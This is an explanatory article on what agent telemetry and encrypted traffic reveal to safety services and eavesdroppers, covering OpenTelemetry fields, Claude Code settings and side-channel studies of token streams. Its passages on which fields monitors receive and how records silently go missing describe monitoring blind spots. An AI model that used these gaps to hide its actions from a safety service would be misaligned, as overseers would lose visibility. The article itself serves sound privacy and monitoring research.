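# What metadata from AI agent activity reveals to remote safety services

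## Agents, metadata and the reading of encrypted traffic

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a shell command or a payment service. Many organisations send records of their agents' activity to a remote safety service, a system outside the agent's environment that searches the records for misuse or malfunction. Some leave out what the agent read and wrote, because it may include trade secrets or patient files, and send only metadata: which tools ran, in what order, when, for how long and with how much data. Researchers have known for decades that metadata can reveal a good deal of what encryption hides. How much it reveals about agents, and how much a safety service can detect from metadata alone, are newer questions.

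### How an agent run proceeds

A language model on its own only produces text. It can draft an email, but the user has to send it and report the result to the model. In an agent, a program handles these steps in a loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools (a model call). The model returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. For a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A long job can repeat this loop hundreds of times. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle of planning, tool calls, feedback and a final response.

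Two open protocols standardise the connections that agents need. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to its developers, connects AI applications to outside systems: files and databases, tools such as search engines and calculators, and ready-made workflows. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. The other, A2A, connects one agent to another. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient. The agent reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A. Before sending the first message, it can read a supplier's Agent Card, a public description of what that supplier's agent can do and how to reach it. The supplier's agent may then call several tools of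 its own, but neither the restaurant nor a safety service that receives records only from the restaurant has access to those steps.

Operators have reasons to want their agents monitored. Zhang and colleagues list several dangers: malicious inputs can mislead an agent, unauthorised tool calls can leak sensitive information, and manipulated feedback from a website or tool can divert a whole workflow. An agent, or an intruder who controls it, cannot easily tamper with records already sent to an outside service, which can also compare activity across many customers. These records, called telemetry when software deliberately sends them to a monitoring system, are simple to produce. The preview of the current MCP version, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes how linked calls can appear as a single tree in monitoring software compatible with OpenTelemetry, a common telemetry standard.

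### One run, with and without its content

Content means the prompts, the model's outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls. Metadata means everything else in the record, such as names, order, times, sizes, counts, errors and identifiers. In an example request from the announcement of the current MCP version, Model Context Protocol (2026), the header contains the name of the tool, "search", and the body contains the argument, "otters". The name is in the header so that a gateway, a relay through which an organisation routes its agents' requests, can direct and meter them without reading the body. A gateway that logs only headers therefore records that the agent used the search tool, but not what it searched for.

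Take an invented run. The office manager of a small clinic asks an agent to check the March laundry bill against the contract and to pay it if the two agree. The model asks for the contract, and the program fetches a long document. The model finds the agreed price per kilo and asks for the bill, which is short. The amounts match. The model then calls the payment tool with the laundry's account number and a sum of €412, the bank confirms, and the agent tells the manager that it has paid. With the content removed, this is left:

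| Start (seconds) | Event | Duration (seconds) | Sent (kB) | Received (kB) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | model call | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 | ok |
| 2.1 | read_file | 0.1 | 0.1 | 41.0 | ok |
| 2.2 | model call | 3.8 | 44.3 | 0.1 | ok |
| 6.0 | read_file | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 | ok |
| 6.1 | model call | 4.9 | 47.0 | 0.2 | ok |
| 11.0 | send_payment | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | ok |
| 12.3 | model call | 1.9 | 47.3 | 0.3 | ok |

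The metadata no longer shows the clinic, the laundry, the sum or the reason for the payment. It still shows that a program read a long document and a short one, spent about five seconds processing them and sent money. This would fit checking a bill against a contract or an insurance claim against a policy, so the metadata narrows down the task class (the kind of job the agent is doing) without settling it. If a fraudster had put a false account number on the bill, the seven rows could look exactly the same.

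Much of the information here comes from tool names, but deleting them removes less than one might expect. In this run the program resends the whole conversation with each model call, so the third row is larger than the first by exactly the combined size of the request and the document. Someone who could see only the rows for model calls could work out that about 41 kB had come in.

The names of agents and tools can also come close to being content. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, points out that agents and tools are often named for their function, so a call to a "contract-review" agent discloses the type of task. A call to "search" reveals very little by comparison. Whether a record counts as metadata is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive it is.

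### What encryption leaves visible

A safety service relies on somebody to send it metadata, but an internet provider or whoever runs the office Wi-Fi can collect metadata without anybody's help, because the agent's encrypted messages pass through their equipment. Encryption makes a message unreadable without the key but leaves its size roughly the same. The machines that deliver the message need to see its destination address, and they can also observe when it is sent. Size, timing, direction and destination therefore stay visible unless somebody disguises them, for instance by padding, which adds meaningless data so that messages of different sizes look alike.

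Dangol writes the view of such an observer as a list of five items for each message $m$:

$$obs(m) = (src,\ dst,\ t,\ \ell,\ d)$$

An observer can see the source, destination, time, length and direction of encrypted traffic, but not its content. Stronger encryption of the content would not hide any of this metadata. Inferring activity from such metadata is called traffic analysis. The lengths and times are a side channel, an unintended signal that carries information about protected data.

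How much an observer learns depends on the vantage point, the place from which they see the activity. Dangol follows an A2A task whose content is all encrypted. An observer at the registry, where agents look each other up, sees that one agent asked for another. An observer on the network sees the connection, the time and size of the request, and the timing and volume of the updates that follow. The network observer can't see the tool name in the MCP header, because ordinary web encryption covers headers too, but an observer at a gateway that decrypts the traffic can.

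Few of these positions are unusual. Dangol looked up where the publicly registered MCP servers run and found that 42% of 1,424 addresses were behind Cloudflare, and 75% were behind Cloudflare, Amazon or Google. The ecosystem is young, so these shares may change, and each company sees only the traffic to the servers it fronts.

The safety service usually has tool names and identifiers that a network observer lacks. But a telemetry record may give only one duration for a whole tool call, while the network shows when each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data) arrives. Results from network traffic therefore cannot be assumed to hold for telemetry, which may reveal more or less.

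### Keystrokes, web forms and web pages

Research on agents uses methods from earlier studies of people typing. *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* (Song, Wagner and Tian, 2001) examined SSH, a program for encrypted remote login. In an interactive session, SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key, so the gaps between packets matched the gaps between key presses. Song, Wagner and Tian measured these gaps for 142 pairs of characters. Pairs typed with alternating hands took less than 150 milliseconds, while pairs typed with the same hand, and especially the same finger, tended to take longer. The ranges overlap so much that a single gap seldom identifies a pair, but it gives about one bit of information, enough to halve the number of candidates.

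That is less than the four to eight bits that a password holds per character, but it adds up. For random passwords of seven or eight characters, the timings made an exhaustive search 50 times faster. Song and colleagues considered only touch typists, so the figure does not apply to everyone. A language model that sends its answer piece by piece produces packets with similar timing patterns.

In 2010 Chen, Wang and colleagues showed in *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* that encrypted traffic could reveal much more personal facts. They inferred which illness a user had picked from a list in a health application, the income range of a family that used a tax program, and words that people typed into search engines. They traced the problem to ordinary features of web design. A user chooses among a few options at a time, or types one letter, and each choice triggers traffic. The choice affects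 what the application does next, so later messages also carry information about it. The pages and pictures that come back also differ in size.

Chen and colleagues also gave a way to measure the leak. If an observation shrinks the set of values the secret could have to $1/R$ of its former size, it reveals $\log_2 R$ bits. For example, if a form offers 64 conditions and the first message is consistent with only 16 of them, the set shrinks by a factor of 4. If the next message leaves 2, the set shrinks by a further factor of 8. Together, the messages shrink the set by a factor of 32, which reveals 5 of the secret's 6 bits. Neither message would have narrowed it that far alone. An agent run looks vulnerable for the same reasons as a web form. The agent picks from a short list of tools, each step depends on the one before, and the results vary widely in size.

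The largest body of work concerns website fingerprinting, the attempt to tell from encrypted traffic which page somebody is loading. According to Chen and colleagues, the idea goes back at least to a private remark in 1996. A student project demonstrated it in 1998. Researchers record the traffic of known pages and use it to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. They have most often targeted Tor, a network that sends traffic through three relays so that no single relay's operator can see both who is browsing and what they are viewing. The first attempt on Tor identified the right page 3% of the time from a set of 775 pages. Later teams exceeded 90% with a smaller set of 100 pages.

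*A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks* (Juarez, Afroz and colleagues, 2014) examined how much of this success depended on laboratory conditions. The 90% came from closed-world tests, in which every trace belongs to a category the classifier was trained on. A real user can visit any page on the web, and this type of classifier assigns an unfamiliar page to the most similar category from its training. The researchers then relaxed other assumptions one at a time. Accuracy fell from 77% on single pages to below 10% when a second page began to load half a second later. A classifier trained on traffic from Leuven was right 67% of the time there, but only 9% of the time on traffic from New York. Even with the same list of pages, accuracy fell below 50% in less than ten days because the pages had changed.

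Newer classifiers perform better. *SoK*, a later survey of defences by Mathews, Holland and colleagues, reports very high performance against Tor traffic. Some of the objections also have less force against a safety service, because its records may already mark where each run begins and ends, which an eavesdropper on Tor has to guess. The objection about change over time still applies, since operators often swap models and tools. Some research on agents still assumes a closed world. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) state openly that they assume both a closed world and an observer who can correctly split the traffic into separate interactions. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifier in both closed and open worlds, and it recognised agents only slightly less well when the traffic included agents absent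 from its training data.

### How to read a success rate

A success rate means little without the chance level, which is the rate that guessing would achieve. The chance level is 1% for 100 equally common pages and about 0.13% for 775, so the 3% success rate was about 23 times better than guessing. An example helps explain the other measures. A factory tests 10,000 light bulbs, of which 100 are faulty. The tester raises an alarm for 90 of the faulty bulbs and, by mistake, for 495 of the 9,900 working ones.

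| Measure | Definition | Light bulbs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that are of the kind sought | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
| Recall | share of true cases that the test finds | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of other cases that set off an alarm | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are true | 90 of 585, or 15% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases with the right label | 9,495 of 10,000, or 95% |

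The tester is 95% accurate, and yet more than five alarms in six are false. (A tester that passed every bulb without looking would be 99% accurate.) With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false-positive rate and $b$ for the base rate, precision follows from Bayes' theorem:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15$$

If half of the bulbs were faulty, the same tester would have a precision of 95%, solely because the base rate had changed. In laboratory studies, researchers often set that rate when they choose how many examples of each kind to include.

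Studies with several categories tend to report variants of these measures. Balanced accuracy, which Pouryousef and colleagues use, is the average of the recall in each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and the macro F1 score averages it over the categories. Top-3 accuracy counts a case as a success if the right label is among the three best guesses. If a classifier gives each case a score, the result also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Some researchers therefore report the area under a curve that covers all possible thresholds. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate, and an area equal to the base rate under the curve of precision against recall.

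Juarez and colleagues applied the formula to their own field. Their classifier was built to detect visits to four popular home pages among tens of thousands of pages. Its accuracy was over 90%, its recall 80% and its false-positive rate 2.6%, which are good results by the usual standards. If users visited 30,000 pages equally often, its precision would be 0.4%, and 996 alarms in 1,000 would be wrong. In a set of real browsing records, however, the four pages made up about 3.5% of visits, and at that base rate precision rose to 53%. The pages a censor or police force would care about are presumably closer to the first case. Discarding the classifier's low-confidence guesses removed more than 63% of the false positives, but the researchers judged that this did not solve the problem.

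False alarms also accumulate over time. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* calculates that, with a false-positive rate of only 0.2%, 18% of innocent users will have set off at least one alarm after 100 page loads, and 86.5% after 1,000. This calculation treats page loads as independent, which is probably too simple because, according to the same critique, false positives belong to particular pages. An innocent page whose traffic resembles the target's will raise the alarm every time somebody loads it. An agent that runs the same harmless job every night could set off a safety service's alarm each time in the same way, and watching it for longer would only add to the false alarms.

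## What a safety service receives when content is withheld

OpenTelemetry, the common telemetry standard, recommends what software should record about AI activity, and the companies that build agents decide which of those fields to send by default. Most now leave out prompts, answers and tool results. The fields that a safety service still receives include much more than times and sizes, and some contain words that a person typed.

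### What the common standard asks for

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, an entry with a start, an end and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model calls and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agents. Each attribute has a level. Software must always send a required attribute, and must send a conditionally required one when a stated condition holds, usually that the value exists. It should send recommended attributes, and it sends opt-in attributes only if the operator asks for them. These are the main ones (a token is a word or part of a word):

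| Level | Model call | Tool call | Agent run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | operation, model provider | operation | operation, model provider |
| Conditionally required | model name, conversation identifier, error type | error type | agent name, agent description, conversation identifier, error type |
| Recommended | token counts, server address, reason the model stopped | tool name, tool description | token counts, server address, reason the model stopped |
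| Opt-in | prompts, answers, developer's instructions, list of available tools | arguments, results | prompts, answers, developer's instructions, list of available tools |

OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often sensitive, it takes up a lot of storage, and regulations may restrict it. An operator who needs content can put it in the spans, or keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a reference in the spans.

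Sensitivity does not explain every level in the table. The full list of available tools is opt-in because it can be very long, but the description of each tool the agent calls is recommended. Over enough runs, a service could collect the descriptions of every tool an organisation's agents use.

The conventions still have the status "Development", and existing software is supposed to keep following the older version it already uses unless the operator chooses the new one. Two agents that both follow the standard can therefore send different fields for the same activity.

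### What Claude Code sends

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports telemetry to an organisation's own monitoring system only after someone turns the export on and sets a destination. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists the fields. When a user submits a prompt, Claude Code sends an event with the prompt's length but not its text. For each model call, it sends the model's name, the duration, an estimated cost and the token counts. For each completed tool call, it sends a tool name, the duration, whether the call succeeded, and the size in bytes of the arguments and the result. A separate event records whether the tool call was allowed and whether a person, a setting or a script made that decision.

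By default, the service receives the tool name "Bash" but not the command the agent ran. If the organisation turns on tracing, a beta feature, the service also receives the name of the first program in each command, provided that program is on a fixed list of common ones such as git.

Every event also carries identifiers. For someone signed in with a Claude account, they include an email address, account and organisation identifiers, a session identifier and a random number for the installation. Another identifier links all the events that followed from one prompt. With a plain API key, or a model hosted on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, only the session and installation identifiers remain. Anthropic explains that when developers build their own agents on Claude Code's software, the account fields identify the application's credential, and the person using the application stays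 anonymous unless the developer adds a name.

Suppose the clinic's office manager had used Claude Code to check and pay the laundry bill. Reading the two documents would appear as calls to "Read", a built-in tool. If the clinic itself had connected the payment service through MCP, the payment would appear only as "mcp_tool", because Claude Code hides the names of tools from servers that users set up. Unlike the earlier seven-row record, this one would include the office manager's email address but would not show that money had moved.

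An organisation can add more with a few settings:

| Setting | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | the text of prompts, and of answers too unless the next setting excludes them |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | the text of the model's answers |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | shell commands, file paths, web addresses, search patterns, hidden tool and server names, full error messages from tools |
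| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | what tools took in and returned, such as the text of files (only with tracing) |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | complete requests to the model and its replies, with the whole conversation so far |
| `OTEL_METRICS_INCLUDE_REPOSITORY` | the name and web address of the code repository |

Anthropic always removes the model's extended thinking, the reasoning it writes before it answers, even under the setting that shares the most content. The default settings also withhold some facts that would obviously be useful to a safety service. For example, when the model refuses a request, the default event shows the refusal and whether it belonged to one of four listed categories, which include "cyber" and "bio", but showing which category requires `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`.

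Security teams may well collect more than the default settings provide. Anthropic's example configuration for security monitoring turns on tool details. Niemi's *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* describes how the security team at the software company Elastic monitors the same agent, and its sample configuration turns on both tool details and prompts. The organisation can also change the records after they leave the agent. It usually runs a collector that receives them first and can delete email addresses or add a department name before passing them on. A vendor's documentation therefore shows what leaves the agent, which may differ from what reaches an outside service.

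### Defaults differ between products and versions

Published descriptions of an agent's telemetry can quickly go out of date. Niemi reports that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, includes prompts and tool details in its telemetry by default. But according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions send only metadata by default, while some older versions still send prompts, answers and tool inputs until they update. An organisation running both versions would therefore send content from some laptops and only metadata from others.

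An administrator who wants to send only metadata has to enter an empty list, written `[]`, in the setting that controls whether content is sent. Anthropic warns that the app treats an empty text value as unset, which causes some older versions to send content. The setting applies only to sessions started from the desktop app. Sessions started on the web or a phone send only metadata regardless of the setting, so a service may receive the text of some of an employee's prompts and only the lengths of others.

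Runlayer, a company that receives Cowork's telemetry for its customers, says that when content is withheld, it still receives tool names, timings, token counts, API errors and success flags in readable form. It receives a placeholder in place of prompts, tool inputs and the error text of failed tools, and marks the session as redacted at the source.

By contrast, Anthropic states that its add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook send prompt text, tool inputs and outputs, and the addresses of documents once an organisation names its own collector. OpenClaw leaves content capture off by default. Cline, a coding agent, sends usage telemetry to its own developer unless the user turns it off. This covers the tools used, timings, token counts and errors, along with a device identifier and, for signed-in users, their account and organisation. "Metadata only" can thus mean different sets of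 fields, and a safety service would have to check the product, version and settings to tell what an empty field means.

### Values on the border of content

Claude Code usually sends values that come from a fixed list and masks values that a person made up. This rule is sensible because a list that a vendor wrote in advance can't contain a patient's name. But the rule has gaps, and OpenTelemetry's conventions do not follow it.

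A kidney clinic might give its agent a tool called `schedule_dialysis`. OpenTelemetry recommends sending the tool's name, which would reveal a patient's treatment if another field identified the patient. Claude Code would replace the name with "mcp_tool" if the clinic had set up the tool's server. The clinic might also write a skill, a reusable set of instructions, and name it `dialysis-intake`. According to Anthropic's field reference as of September 2026, the event for the skill's activation would contain a placeholder, but the records of model calls made under the skill would contain its full name, so the placeholder does little to hide the name from a service that receives both.

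Masking also limits the service, which cannot tell a payment from a weather forecast if both arrive as "mcp_tool". As a compromise, Claude Code identifies each plugin from an outside developer by a code computed from the plugin's name and marketplace. The same plugin always gets the same code, so a service can count how many users have it and follow it from one session to another without learning what it is.

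When an agent fetches a web page, Claude Code treats the page's address as content because it is an argument of the tool call. On the network, the domain in that address is metadata. Anthropic's *Telemetry and egress* advises companies to let the desktop app's encrypted traffic through their firewalls by hostname, which works because the hostname is normally readable when an encrypted connection opens. If an agent fetched a page about bankruptcy from an office computer, the office network could log the domain even if the safety service had received only the tool's name.

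Claude Code and Cowork both withhold the paths of files that the agent reads or edits. However, Cowork sends the paths of folders that a user has connected to a task, regardless of the content setting. Anthropic classes these folder paths as metadata. A folder called `Clients/Ashdown-takeover` could disclose a confidential deal before the agent opens any files in it. Anthropic recommends that organisations with sensitive folder names filter them out at their own end.

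When a tool fails, Claude Code sends an error category such as "Error:ENOENT", which means that a file does not exist. It sends the full message, which may well name the file, only if `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` is turned on. When a model call fails, however, both Claude Code and Cowork send the error message itself. Anthropic cautions that this message can sometimes repeat part of the request that caused it, so the service could receive parts of a prompt that an organisation has decided to withhold. Anthropic also notes that if a company has the desktop app scan skills for problems, the scan summary can quote the skill even with content capture off.

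OpenTelemetry requires software to send an agent's free-text description whenever the application provides one. Its example is "Helps with math problems", but a developer could also write "Drafts redundancy letters for the Leeds factory". If that sentence were in the agent's instructions instead, the software would send it only if someone had opted in. This seems the weakest point in the standard, because the developer may have written the description for colleagues, without expecting it to go to an outside company with every run.

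A safety service that receives only the length of a prompt or answer can sometimes work out the text if it knows the possibilities. Suppose an agent answers loan applications with a single word, "approved" or "denied". Claude Code hides the answer and sends its length in characters, which is 8 for "approved" and 6 for "denied", so the service can tell which decision was made. If the words were "accepted" and "rejected", both would have 8 characters and the service couldn't tell them apart by length. Many different texts could have the same length as an ordinary prompt of several hundred characters, so the service can infer little about the wording from length alone.

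In all these cases, what a field reveals depends on who chose its value, how many values were possible, and what other information the recipient has.

### Who can see what

The table below shows what each party can see of the same run. The rows for network observers and intermediaries follow Dangol's description, and the row for the safety service uses Claude Code's default fields. The rows for tool servers and model providers follow from how agents work.

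| Vantage point | What it can observe | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Network observer, such as an internet provider | source, destination, time, size and direction of each message | content, tool names, accounts, tools that run on the user's own machine |
| Tool server | arguments and results of the calls it handles, with times and sizes | calls to other tools, the user's original request |
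| Gateway | source, destination, times and sizes of everything routed through it; tool names and content too if it decrypts the traffic | tools that run on the user's own machine, traffic that takes another route |
| Model provider | the conversation sent with each model call, including tool results | what a tool did beyond the result it returned, calls to other providers' models |
| Safety service that receives only metadata | tool names or placeholders, durations, sizes, token counts, errors, and session and often account identifiers, including for local tools | prompts, answers, arguments, results, the timing of individual packets |

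The model provider sees by far the most, because the agent has to send it the conversation. An organisation that withholds content from its safety service has usually already given that content to another company. The organisation may still have good reasons to withhold it, such as a contract with the provider or a wish to avoid creating a second copy.

The safety service receives telemetry that lists each step an agent takes on the user's machine, including steps a network observer can't see directly. When Claude Code reads a file or runs a shell command on a laptop, it may send nothing over the network until the next model call, so the observer can only guess at those steps from the size of that call.

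How much a single company can observe also depends on how many agents connect through it. In Dangol's count of public MCP servers, three companies front 75% of the addresses, and the ten largest together front 92%. Dangol presents this as a measure of hosting concentration, which is different from seeing the whole communication graph, the record of which agent contacts which.

The count also gives a rarely used server the same weight as a busy one, so 75% of addresses could account for much more or much less than 75% of the traffic. It leaves out private company servers and servers that run on the user's own machine, which may handle the most sensitive work.

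Dangol's classification of observers has no separate category for safety services. The closest match is an endpoint that keeps logs, which can observe its own interactions and learns more if it pools its logs with others. A safety service with many customers gets pooled logs without collusion, because customers send them on purpose. If a restaurant and its supplier used the same service, the service might be able to join the two halves of an order that neither business could see in full. Tracing makes this easier. When it is on, Claude Code normally attaches a trace identifier to its requests to remote MCP servers, so records from both ends can be matched.

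### Applying network experiments to telemetry

Most published experiments measure what a network observer or a tool server can infer, so applying their results to a safety service is itself an inference. Zhang and colleagues used encrypted traffic between users and agents. In Dangol's main tests, a classifier receives only the data a network observer could record about messages between agents, without each agent's purpose.

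Claude Code's telemetry includes tool names, identifiers, and the exact size in bytes of arguments and results. On the network, those sizes are mixed with encryption overhead and whatever else travels in the same message. However, the telemetry lacks packet timing, and its placeholders can make a dozen different tools look the same. Because the placeholders depend on the settings, a result that holds for one customer's telemetry may not hold for another's.

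Telemetry also goes missing in ways that network traffic does not. Claude Code sends events in batches, every five seconds by default, and loses any unsent events if the process is killed. According to Anthropic, if the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps working and drops the records without showing an error in the application. Developers can also turn off a whole type of record on their own machines unless an administrator has locked the setting. A gap in the records can therefore mean that the agent was idle, that the network failed or that somebody turned the telemetry off, and the service may be unable to tell which. Somebody recording packets on the network would still capture any traffic the agent sent.

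A direct test would record the same agent runs both as packets and as telemetry with the default settings, then train the same classifier on each. It would also need to repeat the telemetry part with tool names masked and account identifiers removed, because those fields probably account for much of any difference between the results.

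## What the token stream of a language model gives away

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and a long answer can take many seconds. Most services therefore stream the answer, sending each piece to the user as soon as the model has generated it. Each piece often travels in its own encrypted message. If the overhead is always 100 bytes, a 105-byte message contains a piece of five characters. A streamed answer can expose the sizes of hundreds of pieces and the time between them, while an answer sent all at once would expose only one size and one delay.

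Researchers have drawn information from four signals:

| Signal | Cause | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Token length | longer tokens make larger messages | network observer |
| Packet grouping | several tokens share a message, and their number can depend on the text | network observer |
| Generation speed | some methods for running models produce predictable text faster | network observer |
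| Cache timing | the provider reuses work from an earlier prompt, so the answer starts sooner | another customer of the same service |

These signals can interfere with each other. When a provider puts three tokens into one message, an observer can no longer measure the length of each, but may learn something from their number. An observer can exploit cache timing without access to other people's network traffic, because a customer can time the answers to their own prompts.

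### Guessing words from their lengths

A huge number of texts can fit the same sequence of token lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, which nearly 800,000 pairs of English nouns would fit. But AI assistants write predictably, with stock openings and standard ways of introducing a list. The researchers trained a language model on an assistant's past answers until it could turn a sequence of lengths into plausible text, and they used its guess at one passage to help it guess the next.

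The researchers tested the attack on 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the paper's summary, it closely reconstructed 27% of them and revealed the topic of 53%, but these figures cover only the first segment of each answer, roughly its opening sentence. For whole answers, it closely reconstructed 9% and revealed the topic of 38%. Openings are easier because they contain more stock phrases. Some of these reveal little, such as a warning that the assistant has no personal beliefs, but others repeat the user's question.

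The test for a recognisable topic was also generous. Weiss and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success if its similarity in meaning to the original was above 0.5, because most people in a survey of 100 thought such sentences gave away the topic. The successes included a sentence about alcohol and liver function that was reconstructed as one about alcohol and sleep, and a sentence about foods that help with mental focus that was reconstructed as one about foods that help with weight loss. In both cases, an eavesdropper would have known the general subject but been wrong about the health problem.

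Success depended on the model's training data. On topics outside that data, the share of openings with a recognisable topic fell from 53% to 28%. When the researchers trained the model on general web text instead of the assistant's answers, it fell to 5%. In real traffic from ChatGPT's website, the share was 38% at quiet times. It was 18% for OpenAI's API (the connection developers' programs use), which sent tokens in pairs. A model trained only on GPT-4's answers also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, so assistants from different companies evidently wrote in similar ways.

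These results describe services as they were in early 2024. Weiss and colleagues reported the problem to the vendors that February, and most patched their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks of messages.

### One topic among ten thousand conversations

Someone monitoring a population may care less about what an answer says than about who is asking about a certain subject. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, such as whether it is ever legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the packet sizes and the gaps between packets for 80 of the versions, and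 tested them on the other 20.

Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 46%, the share of queries that concerned money laundering. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for the least exposed, Amazon's Nova Lite. Packet sizes were usually more informative than the gaps between packets. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100% and gaps alone 64%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put about 18 tokens into each message, gaps were slightly more informative than sizes.

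In real life, far fewer than 46% of conversations concern money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a population with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, a classifier could reach 100% precision while finding 5–20% of the target conversations. For eight of those models, it could find half of the target conversations at the same precision.

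The low recall comes from setting a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Suppose an internet provider monitors ten million conversations, of which 1,000 concern money laundering. A low threshold might catch 800 of them but also flag 0.1% of the others, or about 10,000 conversations, so only 7% of all alarms would be true. A much higher threshold might catch only the 100 most typical laundering conversations, with hardly any false alarms.

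The figure of 100% is less certain than it looks. At 10,000 to 1, with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, the precision formula becomes

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000\,f}$$

For OpenAI's o1-mini, the classifier's projected precision is 100% when it finds 20% of the target conversations, and 10.5% when it finds 50%. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected, would explain the whole drop. The 100% figure therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. If its actual false-positive rate were one in 5,000, it would still raise no false alarms in most such tests, but its precision when finding 20% of the target conversations would be only 9%.

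McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the figures conservatively, and Microsoft, where both work, also calls them projections that depend on the volume and variety of the data. The unrelated questions covered subjects like rainbows and coding courses, so it is unclear how often the classifiers would confuse money laundering with a closer subject such as tax evasion. But a real eavesdropper might do better than the researchers. In a larger test on one model, the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and someone who discusses a topic repeatedly gives an observer several chances to notice it.

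### Why predictable text arrives faster

Packet gaps carry information partly because providers use speculative decoding to make their models faster. A small, quick model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The tokens that pass reach the user together. If a token fails, the large model discards the draft from that point on and continues from there. Text that is easy to predict therefore arrives faster.

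Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, measured the response speed of successive versions of GPT-4. The June 2023 version answered easy and hard requests at the same speed, while the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy ones. The researchers needed to know only that speed now depended on the content, not which method OpenAI had used.

They then used the speed to tell conversations about medical problems from conversations about coding. With openly available models, they were right between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time after several exchanges. On ChatGPT's website, they used packet sizes as well as gaps and were right about 80% of the time from a single answer, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified the user's language from a set of ten about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

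Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, which blurred their timing, and Carlini and Nasr could at first tell two known prompts apart only 60% of the time. When they corrected for the number of tokens in each packet, which they inferred from its size, they were right every time.

Timing patterns can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers on one day and tested them over the following month. Accuracy stayed high for Claude, fell slowly for GPT-4, and dropped suddenly to chance for GPT-3.5 around the end of the month, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

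Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes, since a successful draft puts more tokens into a packet. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked a model on a server more than 1,500 miles away. They identified the right question 77.6% of the time using packet sizes and 14.4% of the time using the gaps between packets, compared with 2% for guessing. When they simulated a busy server, accuracy using gaps fell to 6.4%, while accuracy using sizes did not change.

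The 77.6% accuracy applies when the observer has the exact list of questions and the model runs at a low temperature, the setting that controls how much its wording varies. At a high temperature, accuracy fell to 24%. With three other versions of speculative decoding, rephrasing the questions reduced accuracy to between 19% and 40%, which would still be useful to someone trying to learn which disease a person was worried about. Making every token the same length would not remove the signal, because packets would still contain different numbers of tokens, and Wei and colleagues were still right more than half the time with this change.

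### Caches that customers share

Providers also save time by storing part of the work they do on a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse that work and start its answer sooner. When customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast start that somebody else has recently sent the same text.

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They detected it at eight, and at seven of those all customers shared the cache. After they reported this, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

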